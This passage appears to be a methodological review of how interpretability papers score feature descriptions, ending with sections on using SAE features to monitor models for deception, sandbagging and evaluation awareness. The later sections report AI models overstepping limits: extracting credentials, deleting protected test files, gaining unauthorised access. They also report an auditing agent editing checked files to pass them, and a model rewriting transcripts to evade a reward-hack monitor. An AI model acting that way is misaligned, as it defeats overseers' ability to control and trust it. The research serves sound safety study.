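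An exclusion rule can also make one method score higher if it applies only to that method. Suppose two methods write identical descriptions of 100 units, averaging 0.60 on 80 easy units and 0.20 on 20 hard ones. If one method skips the hard units, it scores 0.60 and the other scores 0.52. SIEVE, the method of Ji and colleagues, had a filter of this kind that its competitors lacked. When MAIA returned no description for some units, Oikarinen's team ran it again instead of excluding them. This is more favorable to MAIA than scoring those units as zero, but it keeps the units the same for every method.

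### Choosing the most promising units

Some researchers pick units because they look promising and say so, but the selection can still affect the result. If the scores of 2,560 descriptions were normally distributed with a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.15, the ten highest would average about 0.74.

Bocini's master's thesis, *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence* (2025), tested ten of the 2,560 neurons in one layer of a version of CLIP. All ten had high selectivity, meaning they responded much more strongly to pictures of one concept than to other pictures. Bocini averaged selectivity with three other measures: the neuron's effect on the network's output, its stability when the picture is altered, and how often people recognise the concept. This average separated the ten neurons far better than selectivity alone, which was close to 1 for all of them.

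The choice of neurons made that almost inevitable. Height matters a great deal for getting onto a professional basketball team, but it varies little among the players, so it is a poor guide to which of them plays best. Bocini also found that the combined score without the human ratings predicted those ratings better than selectivity did, explaining about 20 percentage points more of their variance. This is weak evidence, because with ten neurons an unrelated measure would explain 11% of the variance on average.

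Bocini's score also treats missing data in three ways. A neuron with no qualifying pictures gets zero for human recognition, which can lower its total by up to 0.25. The measure of the neuron's effect leaves out pictures that fail a technical check, and the stability measure uses only altered pictures that people still recognise.

Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, looked for features that changed when a language model learned to handle images. In one model, they narrowed about a million features to 711 related to spatial reasoning. GPT-4o mini then described the features they found. The example in the main text, about which way objects are facing, has an F1 of 0.8. Batra and colleagues call it representative, but the main text gives no average to compare it with. They treat these descriptions as a qualitative check rather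 than a main result.

Results from Batra and colleagues show how much selecting the top features can raise a headline figure. They removed features one at a time and measured how often harmful requests still succeeded. The abstract gives an average reduction of 24% for six features, the top one in each category of harm. Across all 1,061 candidate features, the average reduction was 9.67%. Both figures are in the paper, but someone who reads only the abstract could easily take 24% as typical. A minority of candidates made the model's output collapse when removed, and the researchers needed a separate filter to exclude them.

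### Significance tests for single labels

A researcher can also test each label separately and report how many do better than chance. Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2025), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, did this for all 64 neurons in one layer of an image network trained to recognise ten kinds of scene. They proceeded as follows:

1. For each neuron, collect the images with at least 80% of its highest activation and those with at most 20%.
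2. Have a program search a hierarchy of concepts from Wikipedia for the label that best separates the two groups.
3. Retrieve up to 100 pictures for that label from Google Images. Confirm the label if at least 80% of the first 80 activate the neuron.
4. Use the remaining 20 to test whether the neuron responds more strongly to them than to pictures retrieved for other labels.

Of the 32 confirmed labels, 29 passed the significance test at p < 0.05. These 29 make up 91% of the labels tested but cover 45% of the neurons in the layer.

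When many labels are tested at once, some useless ones will pass by luck. The test is two-sided, but a label passes only if its own pictures activate the neuron more, so a useless label has about a 2.5% chance of passing. On average, about 25 of 1,000 useless labels would pass, compared with fewer than one of 32.

Two corrections are common. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/32 = 0.0016. Of the 32 labels, 26 pass, and the same 26 pass if the threshold is divided by 64, the total number of neurons. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict. It sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th value is at most 0.05 · *k*/*m*, and accepts the first *k*. This limits the expected share of false results among those accepted to 5%. Here it keeps all 29, because the 29th value is 0.027 and its limit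 is 0.045. Sen Sarma and colleagues describe no correction, but either one would change their result little.

Corrections matter much more for Batra and colleagues, who used a similar test to find features that are active more often on task questions than on ordinary ones. With a million features and no correction, tens of thousands could pass by chance. They applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction and required a minimum difference in how often the feature was active. The minimum difference is important because their test treats tokens as independent. Tokens in the same question are related, so the p-values are probably too small.

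A significant result is also weak evidence that a label fits well. Sen Sarma and colleagues used the Mann–Whitney U test, which is based on AUC. Their published percentages imply that they compared each label's 20 pictures with 1,260 others. With those sample sizes, an AUC of about 0.63 is enough to pass, and with ten times as many pictures, 0.54 would be. The neuron labelled "fence" passed easily (p = 0.0006). It was active on all 20 fence pictures but apparently also on about 79% of the pictures for other labels. Many of those labels name indoor objects, such as "toilet" and "dishwasher", so a neuron that responded to outdoor scenes in general could pass the test with the label "fence".

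Sen Sarma and colleagues tested the confirmed labels on pictures that had not been used to confirm them. Labels chosen for their high scores usually score lower on new pictures, and here 5 of the 32 confirmed labels fell below the 80% threshold. The label "bedroom, duvet" dropped from 85% to 65%. With only 20 pictures per label, some of these drops are probably due to chance.

### How nine papers chose their units

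| Source | Units scored | How chosen | Failures | Layers | Repeats and error bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bau and colleagues, 2017 | Whole layers, such as 256 units | All | Counted: units below the cut-off stay in the total | Mainly the last convolutional layer | One probing dataset, counts at one cut-off |
| Bills and colleagues, 2023 | 307,200 neurons | All | Counted | All | One set of ten passages per neuron |
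| *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, 2023 | 300 descriptions | At random from about 1,700 that scored at least 0.8 | Lower-scoring descriptions excluded | Not limited to one | 20 generated phrases per description |
| Bocini, 2025 | 10 of 2,560 neurons | High selectivity | Some scored as zero, some excluded | One | Repeated with other random seeds |
| *Beyond Top Activations*, 2026 | 100 units in each of two networks | At random | Missing descriptions requested again | One per network | Standard errors, three raters per image |
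| van der Ben and colleagues, 2026 | 100 to 267 features per condition | At random among active features | Inactive features excluded | One per model | 95% intervals, five draws |
| Zhang and Wang, 2026 | Up to 80 features per SAE | 20 from each quarter, by share of activation | Features with under 80 activating passages excluded | One to twelve per model | Significance tests, bootstrap intervals |
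| Sen Sarma and colleagues, 2025 | 64 neurons | All | Unconfirmed labels counted but not tested for significance | One | A p-value per label, one set of pictures |
| Batra and colleagues, 2026 | About 1,400 spatial features found in one model, ten shown | Shown features ranked by effect | Features that make the output collapse filtered out | Several | No error bars in the main tables of effects |

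All nine groups state how they chose their units, and their papers show no sign of undisclosed selection, but their methods differ widely. Bills and colleagues scored every neuron and got mostly poor results, while the 2023 re-examination of their work deliberately started from the best 0.6%. The re-examination's mean F1 of 0.56 is therefore probably higher than it would be for a random sample of GPT-2 XL's neurons.

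Readers can't tell from a paper what its researchers tried and left out. If someone scored six layers and reported only the best one, the paper would look just like a study planned around one layer. Sometimes researchers give a reason for their choice that makes this less likely. Bocini chose the network by following earlier work, and the public Pythia SAEs that van der Ben and colleagues used all came from layer 8. Sen Sarma and colleagues trained seven networks and analysed the one that classified scenes most accurately, a choice that didn't depend on the labels.

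Zhang and Wang evaluated more than 600 SAEs and planned to sample 80 features from each, which would make at least 48,000, but they report sampling "28,000+". Some SAEs must have supplied fewer than 80 features, or none. The study's strict requirement for activating passages could explain this, but the totals don't show which SAEs fell short.

### Equal and weighted averages

Once the units are fixed, most researchers give each one the same weight, so the average measures how well the method describes a typical unit. But a few features account for much of the activity in an SAE, and they barely affect an equally weighted average.

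Zhang and Wang measured this with a metric they call *dominance*. On each token, they divided a feature's activation by the total activation of all features, then averaged that share over many tokens. In the median SAE, the ten most frequently active features supply 7.8% of the activation on an input, and in a few SAEs they supply more than 30%. In an SAE with 16,384 features, an equal average gives those ten 0.06% of the weight.

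The most dominant features were also slightly harder to describe. In Zhang and Wang's ranking test, the scorer got the whole order right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% for the rest. About a third of the SAEs didn't show this gap, but it was statistically significant in five of seven SAE designs. Zhang and Wang suspect that the other two, Gated and JumpReLU, showed no gap because the versions tested had so many features active at once that none was very dominant.

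There is fairly good evidence that the gap reflects a real difference. The 15-word limit on their descriptions could explain it by penalising features with several uses, but the gap remained when they allowed longer descriptions, compared features of similar frequency, or used a much stronger explainer and judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, on six SAEs. It also appeared in 71 of 105 SAEs trained on artificial data with known concepts, where no language model did the judging.

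To reflect how much each feature is used, Zhang and Wang propose multiplying its score *s* by its dominance *d* and dividing by the total dominance:

weighted mean = Σ(*d* · *s*) / Σ*d*

In the median SAE, about a quarter of the features account for 90% of all activation, so the table below gives the most dominant quarter a weight of 0.9 and the rest 0.1.

| | Most dominant quarter | Other features | Equal mean | Weighted mean |
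|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over SAEs | 61.8% | 64.1% | 63.5% | 62.0% |
| SAE with the largest gap | 50.5% | 70.1% | 65.2% | 52.5% |

The choice of mean matters little for the average SAE, but it changes the score of the SAE in the second row, trained on Pythia, by almost 13 points, enough to move it from above average to well below. That gap is the largest among hundreds of SAEs, so chance has probably exaggerated it.

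A weighted mean suits a researcher who wants to know how much of the activity on ordinary text the descriptions cover. It would be a bad choice for someone looking for a rare feature, because that feature would have almost no weight. Large activations also don't guarantee a large effect on the network's output, so a unit's share of the activity is only a rough measure of its importance.

Weighting also makes the average noisier. Suppose 20 of 80 sampled features share 90% of the weight equally and the other 60 share the rest equally. The weighted mean is then about as uncertain as an unweighted mean over 25 features.

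## What papers would need to report and share

Papers need to state choices like these so that readers can account for them, and to make their materials available so that readers can check the results. Which materials readers need depends on what they want to check.

### Repeating a calculation or a whole study

The narrowest check is to repeat the calculation with the same test items and scorer replies. The result should be identical, but it isn't always. Chen recomputed the scores of the 1,001 GPT-2 fuzzing runs from the replies that Neuronpedia stores and got a mean of 0.838, while the scores on Neuronpedia's website averaged 0.845. Neuronpedia also stores a field that records whether each reply was correct, and this field contradicts the reply for 172 of 25,011 items. Applying Neuronpedia's formula to that field gives a mean of 0.821. One set of replies can therefore produce three different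 means, almost as far apart as the published scores of the two Gemma SAEs that Paulo and colleagues compared (0.76 and 0.73).

Repeating a study on a new sample is a stronger check. Researchers don't need the original passages for this, but they do need the sampling rule, the prompts and the model versions. They also need to know how much the score varies between samples, because the new score will differ from the original. If someone tested "dogs" on 10,000 new images, the IoU of 0.286 would usually fall between about 0.25 and 0.32 by chance alone.

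To check whether different measures agree, papers need to score the same units and descriptions with each one. A disagreement between measures isn't a failed replication. For example, the dog unit has a recall of 0.40 and an accuracy of 0.95, and both would stay about the same on new images.

### What researchers have proposed

Van der Ben and colleagues propose that every paper with description scores report five things:

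- the corpus, with its size and domain
- the number of activating examples and how the researchers selected them
- the number of independent draws, with an acknowledgement if there was only one
- the name and version of the explainer
- at least one measure of stability

They suggest measuring stability by running the evaluation several times and changing one thing between runs, by default the random draw. A metric passes if the intraclass correlation (ICC) is at least 0.5 and the lists of top features overlap at least twice as much as expected by chance. They say a metric must pass for a comparison to be reliable, but that passing doesn't guarantee the score is valid.

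The ICC mark is demanding, as none of the four metrics in their own study reached it across draws on either model, and the highest value was 0.35. The overlap mark is very lenient, because two random top-ten lists drawn from 250 features share 0.4 features on average, and passing requires an average of only about 0.8. A researcher who wants ten features to study closely needs far more overlap than that, so papers should also report the number of shared features.

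Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, suggest a much stricter mark for the related problem of finding circuits, the small sets of connections that carry out one task in a network. They resampled the input data 100 times, ran the whole search on each sample, and calculated the IoU between the connections of each pair of circuits. The average was 0.56, and they tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable above 0.8. Two top-ten lists would need to share about nine features to reach 0.8. Changing the method's settings could have an even larger effect than resampling. In one model, some settings produced circuits whose overlap with the typical one was below 0.1.

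Oikarinen and colleagues advise researchers to use a metric that passes both sanity checks, preferably correlation, and to test descriptions on data they didn't use to write them.

Chen recommends four checks on how the test items are built:

1. Next to every score, report the best score that a rule can get without the description.
2. Cut passages so that the strongest token can fall anywhere, and include the special token that marks the start of a text when computing activations.
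3. In fuzzing, mark non-activating passages in the same pattern as activating ones.
4. For simulation, report how much of the score comes from differences within passages.

A replication that left out the start token would grade descriptions against badly wrong activations. When Chen recomputed activations on Neuronpedia's snippets, their median correlation with the stored activations was 0.98 with the start token and 0.08 without it. Without the token, the first word of a snippet produces abnormally large values in the network, and a median of 84% of the SAE's activation falls on that word.

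The fourth check uses a formula that splits a simulation score *r* into two parts:

*r* = *r*₁ · √(1 − *A*) · √(1 − *P*) + *r*₂ · √*A* · √*P*

Here *r*₁ is the correlation between real and predicted activations after subtracting each passage's mean, and *r*₂ is the correlation between the passage means. *A* is the share of the variance in real activations that lies between passages, and *P* is the same share for the predictions. Suppose *r*₁ is 0.1, *r*₂ is 0.9, *A* is 0.36 and *P* is 0.64. The score is 0.048 + 0.432 = 0.48, so nine tenths of it comes from telling passages apart.

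The split can change how readers interpret a comparison. On 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, the commercial model Jev beat GPT-4's published simulations by 0.197 to 0.160. Only 0.010 of that 0.037 lead came from differences within passages. Someone who saw only the totals might conclude that Jev was much better at predicting which words activate a neuron.

### One list, applied to a published result

The table combines these proposals and applies them to the Neuronpedia runs that Chen examined. A dash marks items that neither van der Ben and colleagues nor Chen list, but that are needed to repeat the work.

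| What to report or share | Proposed by | Neuronpedia's GPT-2 fuzzing runs |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | van der Ben and colleagues | Snippets public, licence unstated |
| Selection of passages | van der Ben and colleagues | Typically 20 activating and 5 other snippets of 17 tokens |
| Number of draws | van der Ben and colleagues | One per feature |
| Explainer | van der Ben and colleagues | Descriptions available |
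| Scorer and version | — | Named, but Google has shut one of the two main scorers down |
| Software version | — | Missing |
| Test items as the scorer saw them | — | Text available, marks missing |
| Scorer's replies | — | Available for each item |
| A metric that passes both sanity checks | Oikarinen and colleagues | No: balanced accuracy |
| Best rule without the description | Chen | Missing; Chen later found 0.969 |
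| Strongest token at a random position | Chen | No: in the middle of 91% of activating snippets |
| Same marking pattern in all passages | Chen | No |
| Share of the score from within passages | Chen | Doesn't apply to fuzzing |
| Stability across draws | van der Ben and colleagues | Missing, and one draw can't supply it |

Neuronpedia is one of the easier cases because it publishes the scorer's reply to every item. But its 2025 installation of the scoring software didn't specify a version, so Chen had to check the reconstructed marks against the order of the stored items, which the software shuffles differently depending on the number of marks. The order matched in every run, but would have matched in only 18% of runs if there had been one mark more or fewer. Reporting the version number would have avoided most of this work.

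Papers sometimes need to report the software version as well as the settings. EleutherAI's current software has an option called "center_examples", but since one update, passages have been centred when it is off and not when it is on. A paper that reported the option without the version could easily mislead even a careful reader.

The biggest omission from van der Ben and colleagues' checklist is the scorer, which can affect scores a lot. In their main text, they identify their scorer only as "Gemini Flash", without a version number.

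### What a shared benchmark fixes and freezes

Researchers could avoid many of these problems by all running the same test. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) provides eight evaluations for SAEs and results for more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, trained on one middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and one of Pythia-160M. The SAEs have about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 features, of which between 20 and 1,000 are active at a time.

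One of the evaluations grades descriptions by detection accuracy, using the same language model as explainer and scorer. The activating passages cover a range of activation strengths. According to Chen, they are 21 tokens long and usually have the most strongly activating token in the middle, but they contain no marks, so a rule that counts marks would not work.

If two SAEs go through this test with the same settings, a difference in their scores can't come from the corpus, sampling rule, prompts or judge. Karvonen and colleagues also wanted a single script to run everything in one to two hours per SAE and give the same results every time. But exact repeatability can hide uncertainty, because fixing the random seed selects the same features and passages on every run, and the score would change with a different selection.

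Karvonen and colleagues report the measures separately because a good SAE should reconstruct the network's activity, have features that people can understand, and keep unrelated concepts apart. These aims can conflict. With an unlimited number of features, an SAE could give every input its own feature and reconstruct it perfectly, which would explain nothing. In their results, the Matryoshka design was slightly worse than others on the traditional measures of reconstruction and sparsity but much better at separating concepts.

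A single combined score would depend on how much weight each measure gets. Suppose one SAE scores 0.80 for descriptions and 0.30 for separating concepts, and another scores 0.75 and 0.38. The second has the higher average with equal weights (0.565 to 0.55), but the first does if descriptions count three times as much (0.675 to 0.658). Karvonen and colleagues also advise testing each design at several levels of sparsity, because many of the scores rise or fall with the number of active features.

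A flaw in a shared test also affects every paper that uses it. *SAEBench* introduced two measures of how cleanly an SAE separates concepts, based on switching off the features most related to one concept. When *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* tracked SAEs during training, both measures got worse with more training with 500 features switched off. *SAEBench* focuses on 20 features, but one of the measures also declined for two of four SAEs with only ten switched off. The audit recommends dropping both measures. Its author, David Chanin, also co-wrote *SAEBench*.

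The description score did better in the audit, but it was still too noisy to compare similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of one SAE design with three random seeds each. Only seven of 34 metrics differed between the variants by clearly more than chance, and the description score was not one of them. Many SAE papers compare variants that are about as similar as these.

Scores from a repaired benchmark can't be compared with older results. Sparse probing, for example, tests how well a few features can identify a property of a text, and a newer version uses 113 datasets instead of five. For the same SAE, the newer version raises the score from 0.722 to 0.763 with one feature but lowers it from 0.852 to 0.800 with five. Papers that report a *SAEBench* score therefore need to give the version number too.

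Another risk is that researchers will design SAEs to do well on the test. This has arguably happened before with a different measure. Karvonen and colleagues say that most improvements to SAEs aimed at better reconstruction for a given sparsity, and that the Matryoshka design looks like a step backwards by that measure. A developer who aimed only for a high description score could favour features that respond to single words, because those are easy to describe.

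On balance, a common test is worth having, because without one nobody can compare scores. But standardising the records is safer than agreeing on one deciding number. If papers share their items, replies and activations, others can apply a better metric later, so a flaw in the original one does less lasting damage. Keeping some features and passages private until the final comparison would also make the test harder to optimise against.

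### Rerunning other people's work

Shared materials help only if someone uses them, and peer reviewers seldom have time to run a paper's code. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) gave this job to an AI agent built on Claude Code. The agent reads the report, runs the code, tries to reproduce the results and tests whether they extend to new models or data. It answers a checklist of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the code runs and whether the conclusions match the evidence.

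One study had an AI agent use checklists to evaluate 30 pieces of research on how neural networks work internally, ten written by people and twenty by AI agents. Human experts using the same checklists found 87 failures. The agent found 67 of these and another 51 that the experts had missed. One AI-written project reported a correlation of 0.66 for the circuit it had found. The agent got 0.72 and traced the gap to code that used only the first 20 examples, which the project's report didn't mention. Over 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility problem.

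The agent, which could run code, agreed with the experts on more than 80% of the judgements, but versions that couldn't run code agreed on only about 45%. The agent typically took under half an hour for an AI-written project and about an hour for a human-written one, while the experts took 2.2 hours on average.

The 51 extra issues may include false alarms. Bai and colleagues ran the agent three times and counted a failure if any run reported one, while each project had only one human expert. If each run wrongly failed 5% of sound items, and errors were independent across runs, three runs would wrongly fail 14%. The experts rated the agent's judgements above 4.7 out of 5, but they were co-authors and rated only one run. Early versions of the agent sometimes edited the files they were checking to justify a pass, so Bai and colleagues restricted its access. Such an agent looks useful for finding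 broken code and missing files, but a person should still confirm what it reports.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) calls for reviews that continue after publication, and for a public platform where researchers can post replications, negative results and criticism of a paper at any time. Reporting guidelines would grow out of these discussions and remain open to revision. The paper cites MIAME, a biology standard that sets out the minimum information researchers should report about experiments measuring gene activity.

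In Lan and colleagues' main example, two peer-reviewed papers reached contradictory conclusions about how a network performed the same task. A third paper found that both were partly right, but that their methods made the results impossible to compare. Lan and colleagues also warn that a study can give a false sense of rigour by passing a checklist. The pass marks for description scores carry the same risk, since a scorer can be very stable while relying on a flaw in the test items.

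### What is in use, and what the rest would cost

*SAEBench* is in use. The audit calls it the de facto standard, and van der Ben and colleagues took their Pythia SAEs from it. Many groups also release code, and Chanin released the SAEs from the audit. Everything else here is still a proposal, including the checklist, the pass marks, the platform and the four checks in Chen's preprint of 1 December 2026. In a November survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that reproducibility is "often underreported" and that proposals such as the platform remain largely conceptual. Several of them, including Lan, also wrote the platform proposal.

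The survey has its own protocol, which covers stability, causal tests and studies of whether explanations help people. Barez and colleagues admit that the full version may be too expensive for large studies. The basic steps for description scores are much cheaper. At the prices Paulo and colleagues gave for detection, scoring 500 features on five draws would cost about $15, compared with about $470 for token-by-token simulation. Writing new descriptions for each draw would cost extra.

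Testing every combination of the choices that van der Ben and colleagues varied would take 480 sets of scores, compared with 18 for changing one choice at a time.

The data would take up little space. One of their corpora has 10,000 passages of 32 tokens, and their main SAE has about 160 active features per token. That makes about 51 million non-zero activations, or roughly 400 megabytes at eight bytes each. The items and replies for a typical test take up much less. Copyright may be a bigger obstacle than size. Neuronpedia doesn't state a licence for its snippets, so Chen plans to release identifying codes instead of the text.

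Preregistration, which means publishing the analysis plan before seeing the results, requires little besides time. It is most useful for close comparisons, where a researcher could otherwise choose the metric or draw that produces the preferred winner. Chen wrote decision rules in advance for most of the study. For two Gemma SAEs whose published scores differed by 0.03, Chen decided beforehand that a change of at least 0.03 in the gap would count as important. Correcting the marks changed the gap by only 0.004 with the Llama scorer, and the whole uncertainty range was below 0.03, so the change did not count as important. But Chen will release the plans only when the paper is published, and until then readers can't confirm that the rules were written before the results were known.

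Commercial scorers are the hardest part to preserve. A group that uses one could also run part of its test with an open model and save both sets of replies. Later researchers could then rerun the open model to check that their setup works before comparing a new scorer with the old one.

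## What a safety decision would require of these scores

A company deciding whether to release a model may want to know if a handful of features would reveal that the model deceives users or recognises safety tests. Even a paper that followed all of these rules would leave that question open. Developers have used feature descriptions to search a model for signs of trouble before release, to monitor it during training or use, and to support a *safety case*, a structured argument that a model is safe enough to deploy.

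### Labelled features in system cards

A system card is a developer's report on a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, from September 2025, was the company's first to use tools from mechanistic interpretability. For Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, Anthropic tried several interpretability methods in its alignment assessment, the part of the card that looks for unwanted behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, describes a procedure for monitoring training with SAE features:

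1. List concepts in advance, such as deception, unsafe behaviour and evaluation awareness (recognising a test).
2. Use pairs of contrasting texts to find features that match each concept, and add other notable features found along the way.
3. Sample transcripts from training and record each feature's highest activation on each one.
4. Flag a transcript if that activation is in the 99th percentile of a comparison set.
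5. Have a Claude model group the flagged transcripts, and drop groups where the feature was active for an uninteresting reason.
6. Read the most worrying groups by hand.

One transcript came up because a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for its task's grading criteria, which it eventually found. Another came up because of a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". In that transcript, the model had no tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead.

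Anthropic checked the labels in several ways. For the features it discusses, the card shows the texts that activate them most and the output words they promote. Anthropic also changed some features to see how behaviour responded, and compared features with a separate method that turns the model's activations into text. The chapter on the model's internals doesn't give detection, fuzzing or simulation scores, or the share of flagged transcripts that turned out to matter.

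The features seem to have had little influence on the release decision. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a few partners because of the model's hacking abilities. In a separate risk update, Anthropic relied mainly on other evidence to argue that earlier models were unlikely to have hidden harmful goals, and said it was "further reassured" by a "limited amount" of work on their internals.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is closer to a full safety case. It claims, based on the alignment assessment, that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is unlikely, but lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 includes its analyses of the model's internals in its discussion of how reliable the alignment assessment is. It rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment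 as "low", up from "very low", because of incidents during cybersecurity tests.

### Why an average over random features doesn't help

Suppose an SAE has a million features and 20 of them respond to deception. A random sample of 500 features would have about a 1% chance of including any of those 20, so the mean score would almost certainly not reflect how well they are described. All 20 could have useless descriptions even if the mean were 0.90.

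Scoring the 20 features separately would help, but the usual tests don't measure how well a feature works for monitoring the model's own conduct. A feature could get a perfect detection score and still be a poor monitor. For example, a feature described as "deception" may be active when the model reads a novel about a con artist. A detection test counts that passage as a success because it fits the description, but for someone monitoring the model's conduct it is a false alarm of the kind Anthropic had to filter out in step 5.

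The inputs also differ. Detection tests use samples of ordinary text, half of which activate the neuron, while a safety monitor has to work on rare and often unfamiliar inputs. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a case where researchers found a feature for refusing requests in chat data, but the finding didn't carry over to web text from the same model.

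### When true cases are rare

Suppose a feature is active on 90% of the inputs where a model deceives someone and on 5% of all other inputs. On a test where half the inputs involve deception, 0.90/(0.90 + 0.05) = 95% of the inputs that activate the feature involve deception. If only one input in 10,000 involves deception, a million inputs contain 100 such cases, and the feature is active on 90 of them. It is also active on 5% of the other 999,900, which is 49,995 false alarms. Deception is then present in 90/50,085 = 0.18% of the inputs that activate the feature.

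| False-alarm rate | True cases caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90 | 49,995 | 0.18% |
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

A person who spent five minutes on each alarm would need more than 4,000 hours to review those in the first row. Raising the catch rate from 90% to 100% would hardly help, because the false alarms come from the other inputs.

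The real rate may be lower than one in 10,000. After scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests by other means, Anthropic found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. If each incident was one transcript, the rate was one in 47,000, and about one in 2,600 alarms from the feature in this example would be correct. Anthropic later found a fourth incident in transcripts that the scan had not included, so even a perfect detector run on the scanned transcripts would have missed it.

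The Mythos Preview card contains something close to a false-alarm rate for the method that turns activations into text. The method suggested unspoken evaluation awareness in seven of about 2,700 turns of ordinary internal use, or 0.26%. If all seven were errors, a detector with that rate would be correct in about 3% of its alarms when one input in 10,000 is a true case. In Anthropic's simulated audits, 7.6% of turns showed some evaluation awareness, spoken or not. Most of this is probably real, since 7.6% is far more than 0.26%, but Anthropic warns that false alarms could be more common in high-stakes conversations, which are frequent in the audits.

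Flagging the top 1% of activations has a similar effect. If the training transcripts resemble the comparison set, each feature flags about 1% of them whether or not anything is wrong. With 50 independent features, about 39% of harmless transcripts would get at least one flag. The cut-off therefore determines how many transcripts there are to read, and later filtering has to separate the real problems from the rest.

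The same arithmetic applies to searching for features by their labels. Suppose 100 of a million features respond to deception, and 90 of those have labels that mention it. If one in 1,000 of the other features wrongly gets such a label, the search also returns about 1,000 wrong features, and only about 8% of the results are right. One public SAE for Llama 3.3 70B has a feature that an automated method labelled "Intentional misrepresentation of true capability or value for strategic advantage". *Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging* notes that this sounds just like sandbagging, which is deliberately doing badly on a test. The label is a good reason to test the feature, but it is weak evidence that the feature is active when a model sandbags.

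### What silence is worth

A safety case usually requires the opposite inference, concluding from inactive deception features that a model is probably not deceiving anyone, so the miss rate matters most.

In one Mythos Preview transcript, the model was told not to read certain database records, but its search was too broad and returned the answer to its task. It used the answer without saying so. No worrying feature was active when the model wrote the search, and Anthropic took this as a sign that the access was accidental. The strength of this evidence depends on how often such features would be active during a deliberate search. If they would be active in 90% of deliberate searches and 5% of accidental ones, their inactivity multiplies the odds of an accident by 0.95/0.10 = 9.5. If they would be active in only 30% of deliberate searches, it multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.70 = 1.4, which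 barely changes them. The card doesn't give this rate. It does report that features for cheating became active once the answer appeared, so those features, at least, could respond in that transcript.

Some behaviour may have no feature. In another transcript, the model deleted a test file although it had been told not to modify test files. The text method suggested hidden reasoning about a grader on about 10% of the tokens, but Anthropic found no SAE feature for it and suspects a limitation of its SAE, which may have been too small to learn one. A feature related to self-aware rule breaking was active as the model deleted the file, so someone searching only the features could have found the transcript but would have missed the reasoning about a grader. If existing features cover 80% of the ways a model might deceive people, and catch 90% of the cases they cover, they catch 72% overall. Nobody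 knows the first figure for a real model, because measuring it would require a list of every way the model might deceive people.

Researchers can measure a catch rate by planting known cases. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic without hiding it. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three and flagged neither of two harmless models. This tests the whole audit, which is what a decision depends on, but the sample is small. At 95% confidence, catching three out of three is compatible with a true catch rate as low as 37%, and a monitor would have to catch 29 out of 29 to show a rate of at least 90%. The test also didn't cover concealed sabotage, which worries people most.

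Anthropic has tested whether misbehavior can be concealed from a different monitor, which looks for *reward hacks*, where a model gets a high grade without properly doing its task. The monitor reliably caught about 90% of the hacks tested. Mythos Preview then rewrote transcripts of the caught hacks, with up to 50 edits each and access to the monitor's reasoning, and about 40% of them fell below the level that would count as a severe issue. Three days after publication, Anthropic (2026) corrected the update to say that the test covered only one key component of the monitoring system. A feature-based monitor would need the same sort of test before a safety case could rely on the absence of alerts.

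### Changing a feature can have the opposite effect

Causal tests matter when people want to explain or control behaviour with a feature. In one session, Mythos Preview lacked the credentials for a task and tried to extract them from another process's memory. A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active at several points. Anthropic resampled the session while *steering* the model, which means adding or subtracting the feature's direction in the model's activations. Subtracting it reduced the credential search, as one would expect from the label, and the model kept to ordinary methods. But adding it also reduced the search, because the model more often refused to continue. In some other settings, a moderate increase made bad behaviour more common and a larger one made it rarer.

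The label fairly describes the feature's inputs, but it didn't predict which way behaviour would change. This fits Huang and colleagues' finding that neurons chosen by description mostly had no more causal effect than random ones. Anthropic also found that the effects of single features often changed during training, so the result of a causal test on an early version may not hold for the released one.

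Sandbagging allows a cleaner test because researchers can induce it. *Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging* used 1,000 questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The model scored 58.6% under one system prompt and 15.6% under another that made it sandbag. If steering with a feature raises the lower score, the feature may help expose hidden ability. The post proposes comparing such features with random ones, which is necessary because any disturbance might make a model stop following its prompt. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports that steering with evaluation-related features partially uncovered sandbagging.

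### Test awareness as an example

Evaluation awareness shows how hard it is to get from an internal signal to a decision. Anthropic reported that 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more out of 10 for evaluation awareness, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript and a judge gives the score. A 6 means that the internal evidence connects the awareness to a concrete choice. Like the scores for descriptions, the percentage therefore depends on a judge and a cut-off. cheema's main criticism is that Anthropic hardly estimates, in its system card, in which direction or by how much the awareness changes behaviour.

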